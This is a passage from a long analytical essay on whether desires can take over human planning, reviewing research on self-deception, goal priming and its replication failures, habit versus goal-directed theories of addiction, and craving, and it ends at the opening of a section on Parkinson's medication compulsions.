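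Contestants then sat opposite each employer and stated in a single sentence the probability that they were in the top two. They could give any number. Each extra point of private confidence raised the employer's estimate by about a third of a point, though the true figure could plausibly be from 0.07 to 0.57. Most of this effect remained after accounting for the number the contestant stated, so something in the contestant's manner must also have mattered. At that rate, the 4 points of extra confidence from the first step would have raised an employer's estimate by a little over 1 point.

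In a third of the sessions, the employers first read a short guide to spotting lies. If the theory is right, sincere confidence should help more with these listeners. But very few contestants in these sessions drew a misleading ball, which made it hard to separate the effect of confidence from that of ability. Taken at face value, the results suggest that confidence gave no advantage there, but they are weak evidence either way.

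Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that people overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others, and that this overconfidence made them more persuasive. When people could seek information about how they had done, they searched in ways that were likely to bring good news. Von Hippel was one of the researchers, so the study was not an independent test of his theory.

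The debating competitions only weakly support the theory. Debaters whose beliefs at the start of the tournament matched the side they were later assigned scored slightly higher, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Judges also know that the speakers didn't choose their sides, so a speaker who privately disagrees with his case has no deception to conceal.

### An evolved function and a personal plan

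In Von Hippel and Trivers's theory, self-deception can help people impress others without being caused by a desire to impress them, although the theory can sound like a description of commandeering. A trait can serve a purpose without anyone having planned it. Natural selection presumably favoured hunger because it keeps people alive, yet a man who opens the fridge need not be thinking about survival. Similarly, people who sincerely overrated themselves before an argument may have left more descendants, although none of them decided to overrate themselves.

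People can also plan to deceive themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators question her a year later, she consults the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. The contestants in the 2019 experiment heard about the €15 and soon afterwards gave a slightly higher estimate, without any such planning.

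Only a plan like the official's would count as commandeering, since in the evolved case natural selection, not the person's own planning, fitted the means to the end. To distinguish the two, experimenters could tell contestants that these particular employers always choose the most modest candidate. Contestants who adjust their beliefs as part of a plan should then become underconfident, while those with an evolved tendency to inflate themselves before an audience would probably keep doing so. The 2019 experiments could not separate these explanations because seeming better was always an advantage.

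In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, Pinker (2011) thinks self-deception also requires two records of the same fact, one accurate and one false, with the part of the mind that holds the accurate record controlling what the other part learns. On his view, a single mistaken belief is only an error or a bias. The debaters and contestants gave one estimate at a time, and nobody checked whether they also held a more accurate one, so neither study has shown self-deception by this standard.

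### Motivated reasoning without an audience

If self-deception exists to fool other people, it should be most common when there are other people to fool. *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that much everyday motivated reasoning has no audience. A man playing the computer game *Civilization* at ten in the evening knows he ought to go to bed. With nobody else to persuade, he tells himself that this turn is a bad place to stop and that half an hour won't matter.

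In other cases, people have an audience but their reasoning leaves them worse off. They often insist they did nothing wrong when an apology would plainly have served them better. The post allows that the theory fits some cases. A man who promised to collect his partner but stays talking to friends for two hours will find it easier to defend himself if he first comes to believe that staying was reasonable.

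A defender of the theory could say that the gamer is rehearsing excuses for an imaginary critic, or that a habit that evolved for arguments also operates when people are alone. Either might be true, but nobody would have predicted the gamer's behaviour from the theory, and a theory that can fit any example explains less. The apology is a weaker objection, because a tendency can help on average and still do harm in particular cases.

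The 2019 experiments give the objection some support. Half of each group of four placed in the top two, so accurate estimates of the chance of doing so would have averaged 50%. People who hadn't been told about persuading anyone still averaged 57.8% in the first experiment and 54.4% in the second. So between two fifths and two thirds of the contestants' overconfidence was present without the prospect of an audience. Some of that may be ordinary error about how well other people did, but the wish to persuade can't easily explain it.

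Pinker accepts the theory when an audience might detect a lie, and rejects it otherwise. Suppose a venture has a 35% chance of success and is worth trying. A person who acts only when he thinks the chance is above 50% would have to overestimate the odds to try it. But evolution could instead have produced someone who sees the odds correctly and acts whenever the chance is above 30%. The second design is better because people use the same belief for many decisions. A thermometer that reads too high may get a man to dress correctly, but it will also lead him to leave his plants out in a frost.

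This is a good reason to doubt that private self-deception is useful, but not a reason to think it is rare. The gamer's reasoning may have no function. The post's explanation is that a short-sighted planner in the brain is tricking a more far-sighted one, but the objection to the social theory holds even if that explanation is wrong.

### When the plan comes before the belief

The debaters' false belief came after their plan, whereas in belief distortion it usually comes before. They began with a goal they endorsed and didn't hide, used their general abilities to pursue it, and came to believe part of their case as a result. This shows that people can plan competently while the planning distorts what they believe, but it isn't commandeering, because the goal didn't conflict with their other aims.

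The distortion even affected beliefs that matter for strategy, since a debater who overrates his case by a few points may spend too little time preparing for rebuttals. But the debaters could still list their opponents' arguments, and they were skilled competitors who remained biased despite years of experience. A small error about the strength of a case evidently leaves most of a person's skill intact.

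The order matters when interpreting other evidence, because someone who first met a debater on the second day could easily think he had argued his side because he believed it. The informed gambler might mislead an observer in the same way. He knows the odds at first, but after months of telling his wife that he is about to win back his losses, he may come to believe it. A psychologist who questioned him only then might attribute his whole history of gambling to that mistaken belief.

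## The claim that goals triggered without awareness take over planning

The debaters knew what they were trying to do, even if they didn't notice how it changed their beliefs. But Huang and Bargh think goals can also operate without awareness. Their 2014 "selfish goal" model, which develops that claim, is the most direct statement in psychology of the view that motivated cognition commandeers strategic action.

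### The selfish goal model

The name "selfish goal" alludes to the selfish gene. Natural selection favours genes that get copied, even if they harm the animal that carries them. Huang and Bargh think that an active goal similarly steers a person's thinking and behaviour towards achieving it, whether or not this is good for the person overall.

The model includes three claims besides the one about awareness. The most active goal shapes what a person notices and does until they achieve it. Unconscious goals work in much the same way as conscious ones. Because different goals are active at different times, a person's behaviour can look inconsistent over a longer period.

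Goals often become active through priming, in which a word, picture or other cue changes how someone later thinks or acts. The informed gambler might decide in the morning to save his money for the rent, then walk past a betting shop. If the model is right, seeing the shop could activate his goal of playing, and he would start thinking of ways to get cash and what to tell his wife.

The claim about the most active goal is the one that amounts to commandeering, since inconsistent behaviour could also come from impulse or habit. But that claim depends on what counts as a goal. In *Unconscious Goals*, one of many published commentaries on the model, the philosopher Bence Nanay objects that its definition of a goal covers both the end of one particular action, such as closing a hand around a cup, and an end that a person could reach in many ways, such as getting a drink. Only the second kind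 calls for planning. An experiment in which a cue makes people do one thing slightly more often could therefore support the model without showing that anyone planned.

### Six experiments on hijacking

In *Unconscious goal activation and the hijacking of the executive function*, Marien, Custers and colleagues (2012) tested whether an unconscious goal takes over executive function, the abilities people use to hold information in mind, switch between tasks and suppress distractions. If pursuing the goal uses these abilities, people should do worse on an unrelated task that needs them.

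In six experiments, Marien and colleagues used subliminal cues, which people were not supposed to see consciously, to activate goals to socialise, do well academically, or achieve something that mattered to them personally. People then did tasks such as holding back an automatic response or spotting errors in a text. Activating a goal made them worse at these tasks.

Some simpler explanations don't fit the results. The cues harmed performance only on tasks that needed executive control, so they didn't make people worse at everything. The effect did not depend on how motivated people were to do the task, so they probably hadn't just stopped trying. It was also stronger when the goal had personal value, which suggests the cue's content mattered.

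The experiments show that something occupied executive function, but not what people were using it for. A man worried about his daughter's operation will also miss typing errors, and craving can occupy a smoker's mind whether or not he is planning how to get a cigarette.

A hijacking should also improve performance on tasks that serve the goal. Suppose people normally score 80 on each of two tasks, and only one of the tasks would help them make friends. If a goal of socialising has taken over their executive function, they might score 75 on the unhelpful task and 85 on the helpful one. If thoughts of company only distract them, they might score 75 on both. Marien and colleagues' summary of their six experiments reports worse performance on tasks unrelated to the goal, but no improvement on tasks that serve it.

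It is also uncertain whether the goals were unconscious. Srinivasan (2014), in *Are there really autonomous "unconscious" goals that drive behavior?*, points out that most such studies, including this one, use a separate test in which people try to classify the cues. If the group does no better than chance, the researchers conclude that nobody could see the cues. But this test can miss a few people who see something. Suppose 30 people each classify 40 cues, and five of them see enough to get 60% right while the rest guess. On average the group will get 620 of the 1,200 right, but a group that only guessed would get at least that many right about one time in eight.

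This objection matters less for the claim that desires take over planning than for the model as a whole. Marien and colleagues found a similar effect when people were aware of the goal, and a desire can take over a person's planning even when he knows he has it.

### Attempts to replicate goal priming

Capa (2011) notes that most studies of unconscious goals used cues people could see, and assumed that people didn't realise the cues were affecting them.

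In a well-known experiment published in 2001, John Bargh and colleagues gave students a word-search puzzle containing either neutral words or words such as "win", "compete" and "succeed". Students who had seen the achievement words found more of the hidden words in later puzzles, and the two groups' averages differed by about 0.70 standard deviations. In another experiment, a five-minute delay after the first puzzle more than doubled the effect. Bargh's team took this as a sign that the words had activated a goal, because a goal should grow stronger until the person achieves it.

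In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated both experiments as closely as they could. Each student drew a sealed puzzle from a box, so the experimenter could not know which words the student had seen. The students then had ten minutes to find 30 words in three new puzzles. In the second experiment, they spent five minutes drawing their family tree before starting the new puzzles.

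| | Number of students | Words found after achievement words | Words found after neutral words | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 98 | 17.8 | 19.4 | −0.24 |
| Five-minute delay | 66 | 19.3 | 19.3 | −0.03 |

If the true effect had been 0.70, the first experiment would have had a 93% chance of detecting it and the second an 80% chance. Both would have had less than a 20% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20. The first result is still evidence against even a small benefit, because its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.64 to 0.15.

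The original result may have been due to chance or to the puzzles themselves. Bargh's team seems to have used only one puzzle for each set of words. If the achievement puzzle happened to have more diagonal words, for instance, it might have given people practice for the later puzzles. Harris and colleagues used five versions of each puzzle. Bargh suggested that their experimenter's waiting outside the room might have mattered, but other researchers have reported priming effects in experiments run over the internet.

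These failures make it less reasonable to rely on published priming experiments that nobody has repeated, though they don't directly refute Marien and colleagues, who used hidden cues and measured harm to performance on an unrelated task.

### What the averages show

In *On Priming Action*, Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016) summarise a meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies) of 352 effects from 133 experiments. The average effect was between 0.33 and 0.35 standard deviations, about half of what Bargh's team had found. At that size, someone who has seen the relevant words would outdo someone who hasn't about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. In the word-search task, that would mean finding slightly more than one extra word out of 30.

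Publication bias could inflate this average. With 78 people, the number in Bargh's first experiment, a difference has to be at least about 0.45 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.20 and journals published only significant results, every published study of that size would report more than twice the true effect. Weingarten and colleagues judge that publication bias had little influence on their result, but researchers can judge this only indirectly, by using the results they can find to infer what is missing.

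A later meta-analysis, *Priming Behavior* (2023), also found an effect that remained after adjustments for possible publication bias. It gives the selfish goal model some support, because cues that referred to a behaviour had a weaker effect when people valued the behaviour less, while the effect of other cues did not weaken. Goal-directed action should weaken when people value it less, as in tests of outcome devaluation, but a mere association between a word and an action need not.

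An average can be positive even if the effect is unreliable. Suppose the average is 0.35 but the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of 0.3. With enough studies, researchers might be confident that the average lies between 0.29 and 0.41. The true effect in the next study could still be anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.94, and in about one study in eight the cue would truly have the opposite effect. A blog post critical of priming research, Replication Index's *Priming* (2026), argues that the results in the 2023 meta-analysis vary so much that the plausible range for a new study includes negative effects.

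Some cues probably have a small effect on behaviour, but the average effect doesn't show which ones, or whether a particular result, such as the hijacking of executive function, is real.

### Why one goal wins over another

Ainslie, the psychiatrist who explained self-deception by the way people value delayed rewards, accepts much of the model in *Selfish goals must compete for the common currency of reward* (2014). He too sees a person as competing processes with no central self in charge. But he argues that Huang and Bargh never properly explain what makes one goal win, since they give priming a large role without saying why some cues have more power than others when goals conflict.

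Ainslie explains self-defeating goals in terms of reward. Huang and Bargh's examples, such as eating tempting food or putting off work, all set a short-term payoff against a long-term one. The way people discount delayed rewards makes a goal much more powerful when they could satisfy it immediately.

Long-term goals can gain strength too, if a person sees today's choice as a test case for later ones. Suppose a slice of cake is worth 10 to a man on the spot, while skipping it would bring a benefit worth 25 three days later. If value again falls as 1 / (1 + *D*), with the delay *D* now in days, skipping the cake is worth 25/4, or about 6, so he eats it. But suppose he faces the same choice every day for ten days and expects to do each day whatever he does today. Eating all ten slices is now worth

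10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29,

while skipping them all is worth

25 × (1/4 + 1/5 + … + 1/13) ≈ 34.

So he skips the cake, even though neither the cake nor the benefit of skipping it has changed.

On Ainslie's account, a cue alone can't make someone pursue a goal that offers him little reward. He compares priming to hypnosis, and notes that hypnotists can't make their subjects do things they find repugnant. His argument seems a good objection to the idea that priming determines which goal a person pursues, but it doesn't rule out commandeering. A gambler may still plan skilfully for a bet while the prospect of playing outweighs everything else. Ainslie's account only requires that the bet be rewarding enough to compete with his other options.

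### Whether unconscious goals work against the person

Moskowitz and Balcetis (2014), in *The conscious roots of selfless, unconscious goals*, object to the word "selfish". They argue that unconscious goals originate in conscious choices people make for their own well-being, and that these goals work by directing attention early on, to the person's benefit. A woman who has decided to save for a house might notice bargains without trying to. They add that a goal ends when it succeeds, unlike a successful gene, which is copied.

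The first point fits Marien and colleagues' experiments well. Their participants were pursuing friendship, academic success or something they valued personally, and the effect was stronger when they valued the goal more. These goals interfered with the experimenter's task, but nothing suggests that the participants would have disowned them. The experiments therefore don't show the conflict of aims that commandeering requires.

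The third point is weaker. A gambler's urge to play may end once he has placed a bet, but it can return the following week, and by then he may have spent the rent. A goal that began as a sensible choice can also do harm later. For example, a man who took up gambling as a cheap hobby may continue after it becomes expensive.

Srinivasan questions whether an unconscious goal could act independently. He describes the mind as a hierarchy in which conscious intentions usually operate over longer periods and control the more immediate goals beneath them. A participant in a priming experiment has consciously agreed to do the task. On this view, a cue affects the participant only because that conscious goal has activated the relevant lower-level process.

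Seitchik and Harkins (2014) offer some support for this. They primed some people with an achievement goal, then asked everyone to think of uses for a common object. They also varied the instructions and whether people expected the experimenter to evaluate their ideas. The effect of the prime seemed to depend on how the instructions defined the task and how people consciously responded to them.

Srinivasan also predicts that unconscious goals should have little or no influence when a person is busy with a demanding task. Marien and colleagues' results are somewhat at odds with this, because unconscious goals affected performance on tasks that needed executive control. But they measured how much the goal harmed performance on the task, not whether people made progress towards the goal. If Srinivasan is right about the hierarchy, unconscious goals would mostly influence immediate behaviour,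 so they would be unlikely to direct a plan that lasts for weeks.

### What is left without the priming evidence

Without the priming experiments, there is little reason to believe that a passing cue can activate an unconscious goal that draws on a person's full abilities. The claim that people pursue contradictory goals at different times is still plausible because it never depended on priming. Anyone who has broken a diet has some evidence for it, and Ainslie can explain it whether or not the goals are conscious.

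Commandeering is also about as plausible as before, since the informed gambler doesn't need to be unaware of what he wants. But the priming research would have given it only limited support even if every experiment had replicated, because the participants searched for words, held back responses and looked for errors in a text. As in the cold-water experiment, nobody had to get around an obstacle or hide what they were doing for weeks, both of which people addicted to drugs often have to do.

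## Whether drug seeking is habit or planning

Someone addicted to heroin may have to raise money, find a seller and agree on a price every day. If he also wishes he could stop, his addiction seems to have commandeered his planning. But one of the leading theories of addiction treats drug seeking largely as a habit. If that is right, familiar cues set off his search for heroin, and his planning may have little to do with it.

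### The habit theory and its main test

The neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins developed the habit theory. Everitt (2014), in *Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories*, argues that people and animals at first seek a drug as a goal, but that cues associated with it increasingly trigger the seeking directly. Drug use becomes compulsive in only some users, when the prefrontal cortex, which helps to restrain behaviour, loses control over the habit. Everitt links these changes to a shift from the lower (ventral) to the upper (dorsal) part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain.

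Researchers test for habit with outcome devaluation. For example, after a rat has learned to press a lever for food, the experimenter lets it eat its fill of that food or makes it ill after eating some. The experimenter then checks whether the rat presses less, as a goal-directed rat should. The lever delivers no food during the test, because a rat that kept getting unwanted food could unlearn the habit and then look goal-directed.

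*Addiction is driven by excessive goal-directed drug choice under negative affect* (Hogarth, 2020) reviews four experiments in which rats learned one response for a drug and another for food. The rats worked less for the food after the experimenters devalued it, but they did not work less for the drug after it was devalued. This is the main evidence that drug seeking is especially prone to become a habit.

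These habits were fragile, however. The rats cut back as soon as the response delivered the devalued drug again. Rats also usually remain goal-directed if they can choose between two levers for different rewards in the same session. Hogarth argues that people nearly always have alternatives, and that their drug seeking usually gets them the drug, so habits of this kind can't explain much human addiction. Defenders of the habit theory answer the first problem by proposing a further stage, compulsion, in which the habit no longer adapts even when its results are bad.

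### Rats that solved a new puzzle every day

In *Are cocaine-seeking “habits” necessary for the development of addiction-like behavior in rats?* (2017), Singer, Fadanelli and colleagues gave 46 male rats a task that no fixed routine could solve; 34 worked for cocaine and 12 only for food. Each cage contained a wheel, a lever and a hole for the rat's nose. On each of 20 days, the rats had to find a new way of using these to gain access to a second lever, which delivered cocaine.

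On the fifteenth day, for example, a rat had to press the first lever exactly four times and then turn the wheel twice. A tone sounded after each correct step. A fifth press, or a poke in the hole, sent the rat back to the beginning. When it succeeded, it could take cocaine for five minutes, then had to wait 25 minutes before trying again. It had up to ten tries a day.

The rats got better at each puzzle during the day, but even in the last few tries only about 45% of their responses were correct. They did not start new puzzles any better than they had started earlier ones. They also worked faster over the four weeks, although the puzzles became harder. A rat that failed for 10 or 15 minutes got access to cocaine with its next response anyway, so it could succeed by persisting without solving the puzzle. But a rat that only persisted would not have improved during the day.

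The rats still developed signs of addiction. They took more cocaine over the weeks and worked harder to keep up their preferred dose. After a week in which pressing the cocaine lever did nothing, a light that had accompanied the drug started them pressing it again.

Fifteen rats completed all the tests. Singer and colleagues classed a rat as prone to addiction if it was in the top third on at least two of three measures: how hard it would work for cocaine, how strong a shock it would endure, and how long it kept trying when there was no cocaine. Five rats qualified, but that count means little because some rats will rank highest in any group. Before the puzzles, these five had not scored unusually high on effort or shock tolerance. They were bound to score higher than the others afterwards, because the classification used those later scores. The five also got faster at the puzzles while the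 other ten did not, which is more informative because the classification did not use puzzle performance.

Singer and colleagues then blocked dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, in two parts of the striatum. In eight rats, they injected the blocking drug into the core of the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral striatum, and both doses reduced cocaine seeking. In seven others, they injected it into the dorsolateral striatum, which the habit theory associates with established habits. The higher dose had no effect, and the lower dose increased seeking. Control over cocaine seeking had apparently not shifted to the dorsal striatum, though the groups were small and the analysis covered only one try per rat at each dose.

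The experiment's main weakness is that nobody devalued the cocaine. The 12 rats that worked for food tried less after eating their fill, so the puzzles probably keep behaviour goal-directed in general, but cocaine might be different. Singer and colleagues also point out that six rats largely stopped working on the puzzles when the tones were missing, which they take as a sign that the rats were sensitive to the consequences of their actions. This result is ambiguous, because a habit triggered by the tones would also stop without them.

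Even so, the results make it hard to argue that an animal must develop a habit of seeking cocaine before it shows signs of addiction. They don't show that habits are unimportant in people, or that these rats had none, because Singer and colleagues didn't test whether pressing the cocaine lever itself had become habitual. A person may likewise light a cigarette without thinking but have to plan how to get heroin. The psychologist Stephen Tiffany, whom Singer and colleagues quote, wrote in 1990 that a street addict who needs a new way to get heroin each day "would never be able to fully automatize" this part of his drug use.

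### Hogarth's case for goal-directed choice

Hogarth argues that addicted people choose drugs mostly because they expect a lot from them, particularly when they feel bad. In experiments that offer a choice between a drug and another reward, such as food, people with more severe dependence choose the drug more often. They also say they would buy more of it.

Choices to seek a drug depend on how much the person values it at the time. Young smokers learned that one response earned points towards tobacco and another towards chocolate. After they had smoked as much as they wanted, read health warnings or taken nicotine through the nose, they chose tobacco less often, even though the experimenters no longer showed them what each response earned. If they had been acting from habit, they should have kept choosing tobacco as often as before.

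Hogarth also counted the studies that could have supported the rival theories:

| Type of study | Tests | Tests that supported habit or compulsion |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome devaluation in people | 11 | 3 |
| Two-stage choice task in people | 9 | 4 |
| Punishment with shocks in animals | 15 | 4 |

In the three devaluation tests that favoured habit, the drug users or the more dependent smokers also understood the task less well. Hogarth suspects that they weren't paying much attention. Someone who doesn't know which response earns which reward can't avoid the devalued one, even if they are good at planning.

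In the two-stage task, a person picks one of two symbols, A or B. A usually leads to one pair of further options and B to another, but 30% of the time they swap. Suppose he picks A, happens to reach the pair that usually follows B, and wins. If he is planning, he should pick B next, because B is more likely to lead back to the winning option, but if he just repeats whichever choice came before a win, he will pick A again. Four of the nine studies reported that addiction was associated with less planning or more repetition, though in one of them the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for how quickly people think. None measured how well people understood the task.

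In 11 of the 15 animal studies, the animals that kept working for a drug despite shocks also valued it more on a separate measure. Compulsion should make some animals persist whether or not they value the drug more than others do. Suppose one rat values cocaine at 10 and another at 5, and both dislike a shock equally, at 6. Only the first will keep working for the cocaine.

### How a bad mood changes the choice

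In another experiment, smokers smoked as much as they wanted, and the experimenters then put some of them in a good mood and others in a bad one. Those in a good mood chose tobacco less than before, but those whose mood worsened chose it more, even though they had just smoked. In a similar experiment, reading gloomy statements led drinkers to choose alcohol more often, but only if they had said they drank to cope with bad feelings.

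Hogarth uses this to explain why addiction is harmful even if it is goal-directed. Suppose staying sober is worth 10 to a man and a drink is normally worth 6. After a row at work the drink is worth 14, so he goes out to find one, and the next morning he regrets it. Ainslie's account of delayed rewards predicts a similar reversal when a drink is close at hand. On either account, the man's planning serves a goal he rejects for most of the week.

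The evidence for mood's role in addiction is less consistent than Hogarth's title suggests. Many studies have found no link between how dependent people are and how much a bad mood increases their desire for a drug. This increase is more closely linked to psychiatric symptoms and to using drugs to cope, so bad moods may drive addiction in only some people.

None of the 11 devaluation studies devalued the drug on which a patient was dependent. The tests that devalued a drug used young smokers who were not in treatment, while the tests on patients used crisps and chocolate, pictures of fruit, or shocks that patients could avoid. The studies show that addicted people can pursue goals in general and that smokers pursue tobacco as a goal, but a patient's alcohol or cocaine use might still be more habitual.

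### Rats whose habits survived punishment

More recent evidence from rats supports the habit theory. In *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*, Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023) tested 54 male and female rats that had to work at one lever before they could take cocaine at another. On four days, the rats received a shock on a third of their attempts. The researchers called a rat resistant if it still completed at least 65% of its usual number of attempts by the fourth day.

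They tested for habit before and after the punishment by giving each rat a dose of cocaine just before it could start pressing. A goal-directed rat should press less when it has already had enough cocaine. Suppose a rat makes 20 presses after the dose and 60 on a day without one. Its score is 20 / (20 + 60) = 0.25, which counts as goal-directed because Jones and colleagues set the cutoff at 0.4. A rat that makes 40 presses on both days scores 0.5 and counts as habitual.

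Rats that scored as more habitual after the punishment tended to have resisted it more, with a correlation of 0.43 among females and 0.35 among males. Their scores before the punishment did not predict resistance. Jones and colleagues conclude that habit alone doesn't make a rat ignore shocks. Most rats can switch back to goal-directed control when their behaviour is punished, and on this view the resistant rats are those that fail to switch.

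The association is modest. Habit scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in resistance among females and 12% among males, and the result for males could be due to chance. Among males the correlation was already 0.24 before the punishment and barely changed. Some resistant rats were clearly goal-directed. Rats working for food gave similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to drugs.

A free dose may not always make cocaine less attractive, either. When Singer and colleagues gave rats cocaine after a period without any, the rats pressed the cocaine lever more. A rat that reacted like this in the 2023 experiment would have looked habitual even though it wanted more cocaine. But Jones's group had earlier found that damage to the dorsolateral striatum made rats goal-directed on the same test, as it should if the test detects habits.

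These results are consistent with the puzzle experiment. Rats that repeat one response for weeks can easily form a habit, while rats given a new puzzle each day have little opportunity to do so. Some rats in both groups kept taking cocaine despite shocks, so this behavior may develop in more than one way. To apply either result to people, we need to know how routine their drug seeking is.

### Whether addiction is a compulsion

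Ersche (2024), in *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction*, accepts that addicted people don't turn into robots, but argues that they keep using drugs in response to cues even though they sincerely intend to stop and know exactly what harm the drugs do. Habits become dangerous in the minority of users whose prefrontal control is weak, and she says 15–20% of drug users develop addiction. On her reading, the habit theory was never that all drug use is habitual. Someone who always takes a drug in the same setting may do so from habit, but may pursue it as a goal when an unexpected opportunity arises.

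Ersche also objects that critics rely on qualitative comparisons of studies such as Hogarth's, when quantitative meta-analyses are available. This is a fair objection to counting devaluation tests. If addicted people were more prone to habit, but each of the 11 tests had only a 30% chance of detecting it, we would expect about three positive results, which is what Hogarth found. The objection is weaker against the experiments in which smokers chose less tobacco after smoking, because those found a change in behaviour rather than just failing to find a difference.

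Ersche was replying to *Does compulsion explain addiction?* (Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues, 2024), which takes a position between hers and Hogarth's. Heinz and colleagues think that habits contribute to addiction but differ from goal-directed choices only in degree, and that people can reflect on their habits and change them. Between 10% and 20% of alcohol-dependent patients stop drinking or cut down heavily without professional help. Heinz and colleagues also doubt that shocks are a good model of the harm drugs do to people, because a rat gets the shock straight away while cirrhosis takes years to develop. Ersche answers that the harm need not be immediate, since most addicted patients know about it and keep taking the drug.

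In one study that Heinz and colleagues describe, habitual behaviour was associated with relapse among people treated for alcohol dependence only if they also expected a lot from alcohol. This is a problem for a strict habit theory, because a habit shouldn't depend on what someone expects to get from it.

They also describe a patient with both alcohol dependence and a gambling problem. Things he associated with alcohol made him crave a drink unexpectedly, while his craving to gamble usually came at 6 p.m., when he had previously been able to gamble online. The time of day seems to have triggered the desire much as a cue triggers a habit. But the craving doesn't determine what he does next. If he found his usual site blocked, he could give up, or look for another site and borrow his brother's card.

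Some habit theorists would deny that a desire is involved. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robbins has suggested that when addicted people say they must act, they may be rationalising, and he compares their behaviour to the involuntary movements of Tourette's syndrome. The review expresses doubt that anyone experiences drug seeking this way, and the comparison seems weak for behaviour that takes several steps, such as negotiating with a dealer.

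In a second article, *Habitual Drug Intake Is Hard to Change* (2025), Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues deny that addicted people lose goal-directed control in general. They say drug use can become a habit in a looser sense, a bias towards seeking the drug in certain situations, such as under stress. They add that Ersche's definition of compulsion, as continuing to do things that have become inappropriate to the situation, would also cover behaviour in bipolar and psychotic disorders.

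Ersche's definition also doesn't specify how people carry out the behaviour. Someone who intends to stop drinking, knows what alcohol is doing to him and still goes to great lengths to get it is compulsive by this definition, and he may be planning how to get it. Drug seeking can therefore be both compulsive, in this sense, and planned. Only the stricter claim that a cue triggers drug seeking whatever the person now wants is incompatible with motivated cognition commandeering strategic action, and the evidence for that claim in people is weak.

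### Craving and working memory

If a desire uses a person's general abilities, those abilities should be less available for other things. The psychologists David Kavanagh, Jackie Andrade and Jon May have proposed a theory of craving, called elaborated intrusion theory, that implies this.

*An Imagery-Based Road Map to Tackle Maladaptive Motivation in Clinical Disorders* describes a theory of how craving develops. Cues, withdrawal symptoms and moods trigger mental activity that a person doesn't notice at first. If the activity becomes strong enough, a thought, perhaps of a cold beer, seems to come from nowhere. Because the person associates beer with pleasure or relief, he dwells on the thought and adds to it, often by imagining how the drink looks and tastes. The theory treats such craving as an extreme form of ordinary desire that depends on the same mental processes. Kemps and Tiggemann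 note in *A Role for Mental Imagery* (2015) that most people sometimes crave foods such as chocolate without it causing them any problem.

Forming and holding a mental image takes working memory, the limited capacity for keeping information in mind and using it. If craving needs this capacity, a task that competes for it should weaken the craving. *The reducing effect of visuospatial cognitive load on alcohol craving* reports that craving fell in problem drinkers who did a visual and spatial task. Part of the effect of any such task could be distraction. An equally difficult verbal task would help separate the two explanations, since it should interfere less with mental images of alcohol.

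Competition of this kind should work in both directions, so a man picturing a beer should do worse at reading a map. The fact that a visual task can ease a craving makes this more likely but doesn't prove it. Similarly, Marien and colleagues found that cues for personal goals made people worse at unrelated tasks. *Motivation States for Physical Activity and Sedentary Behavior* describes a related model in which a desire enters awareness, interacts with working memory and can "hijack" a person's thinking, although this is part of the model and not an experimental result.

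However, using up working memory is not the same as planning. *Alcohol related mental imagery* describes a further step in the theory, in which elaborating on the image directs behaviour towards getting what the person wants. Researchers could test this step by checking whether craving a drink helps people solve a problem that would get them one.

### The five tests in rats and people

The puzzle rats meet part of the standard for commandeering. They changed their methods every day and persisted through repeated failure, and some accepted stronger shocks than before. But they used trial and error within a small set of moves, and they had no one to hide anything from.

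The rats also can't meet the first test, which requires a conflict with the individual's other aims. A rat may want cocaine and also want to avoid a shock, but it has no resolution to give up cocaine and no view about how it would like to live. Its desire for cocaine can therefore override only another desire of the moment.

People with addictions often have such a conflict. The patients Ersche describes intend to stop, and Hogarth assumes that the drug temporarily outweighs a goal of abstinence. Some users, though, are content to keep using.

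People are also much better than rats at changing their methods and using general abilities. According to Singer and colleagues, studies of drug users' daily lives describe considerable ingenuity in getting money, finding a source and negotiating a purchase. These observational studies can't isolate causes as an experiment can, but they cover extended planning, which is missing from the laboratory tasks, where participants chose between responses that earned points.

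Accurate beliefs are harder to assess. A buyer has to be right about who sells heroin and what it costs, or he will go without. Ersche says that most patients also know the harm they are doing. But a drinker may know where to get alcohol and what harm it does, and still expect too much from the next drink. In the study of relapse, the patients whose habits put them at risk were those with high expectations of alcohol. If a drinker expects too much because he wants the drink, his desire has distorted his beliefs about the goal but not about how to reach it.

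None of these experiments measured concealment, although it is easy to see why someone might hide a drug problem from his family or employer.

Addiction is therefore better evidence of commandeering than any of the experiments on beliefs, money games or unconscious goals. We still can't easily tell what an addicted person would want if he had never taken the drug, because years of use may have changed his other aims along with his desires. This is easier to judge in Parkinson's patients who develop new compulsions from their medication.

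## Parkinson's patients who acquire new compulsions from their medication

When a Parkinson's patient develops a compulsion from his medication, his doctors know roughly when the new desire began. Parkinson's gradually reduces dopamine in the brain. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, or with dopamine agonists, which act on the same receptors as dopamine, according to the American Academy of Neurology's *Half of Those on Parkinson's Drugs May Develop Impulse Control Problems* (2018). Some patients on agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively, behaviours doctors call impulse control disorders.

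Giving a Parkinson's patient a dopamine agonist comes close to a natural experiment, in which ordinary events change one thing and leave most others alone. The patient is an adult who already has a career, a family and settled views about how to live, and he takes the drug to treat a tremor, not for pleasure. If he then begins to gamble, we can compare the new desire with what he wanted before his first pill and what he wants after he stops. Comparisons between patients are less clean, because doctors choose who gets an agonist and may choose people who differ in other ways.

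### How many patients develop compulsions

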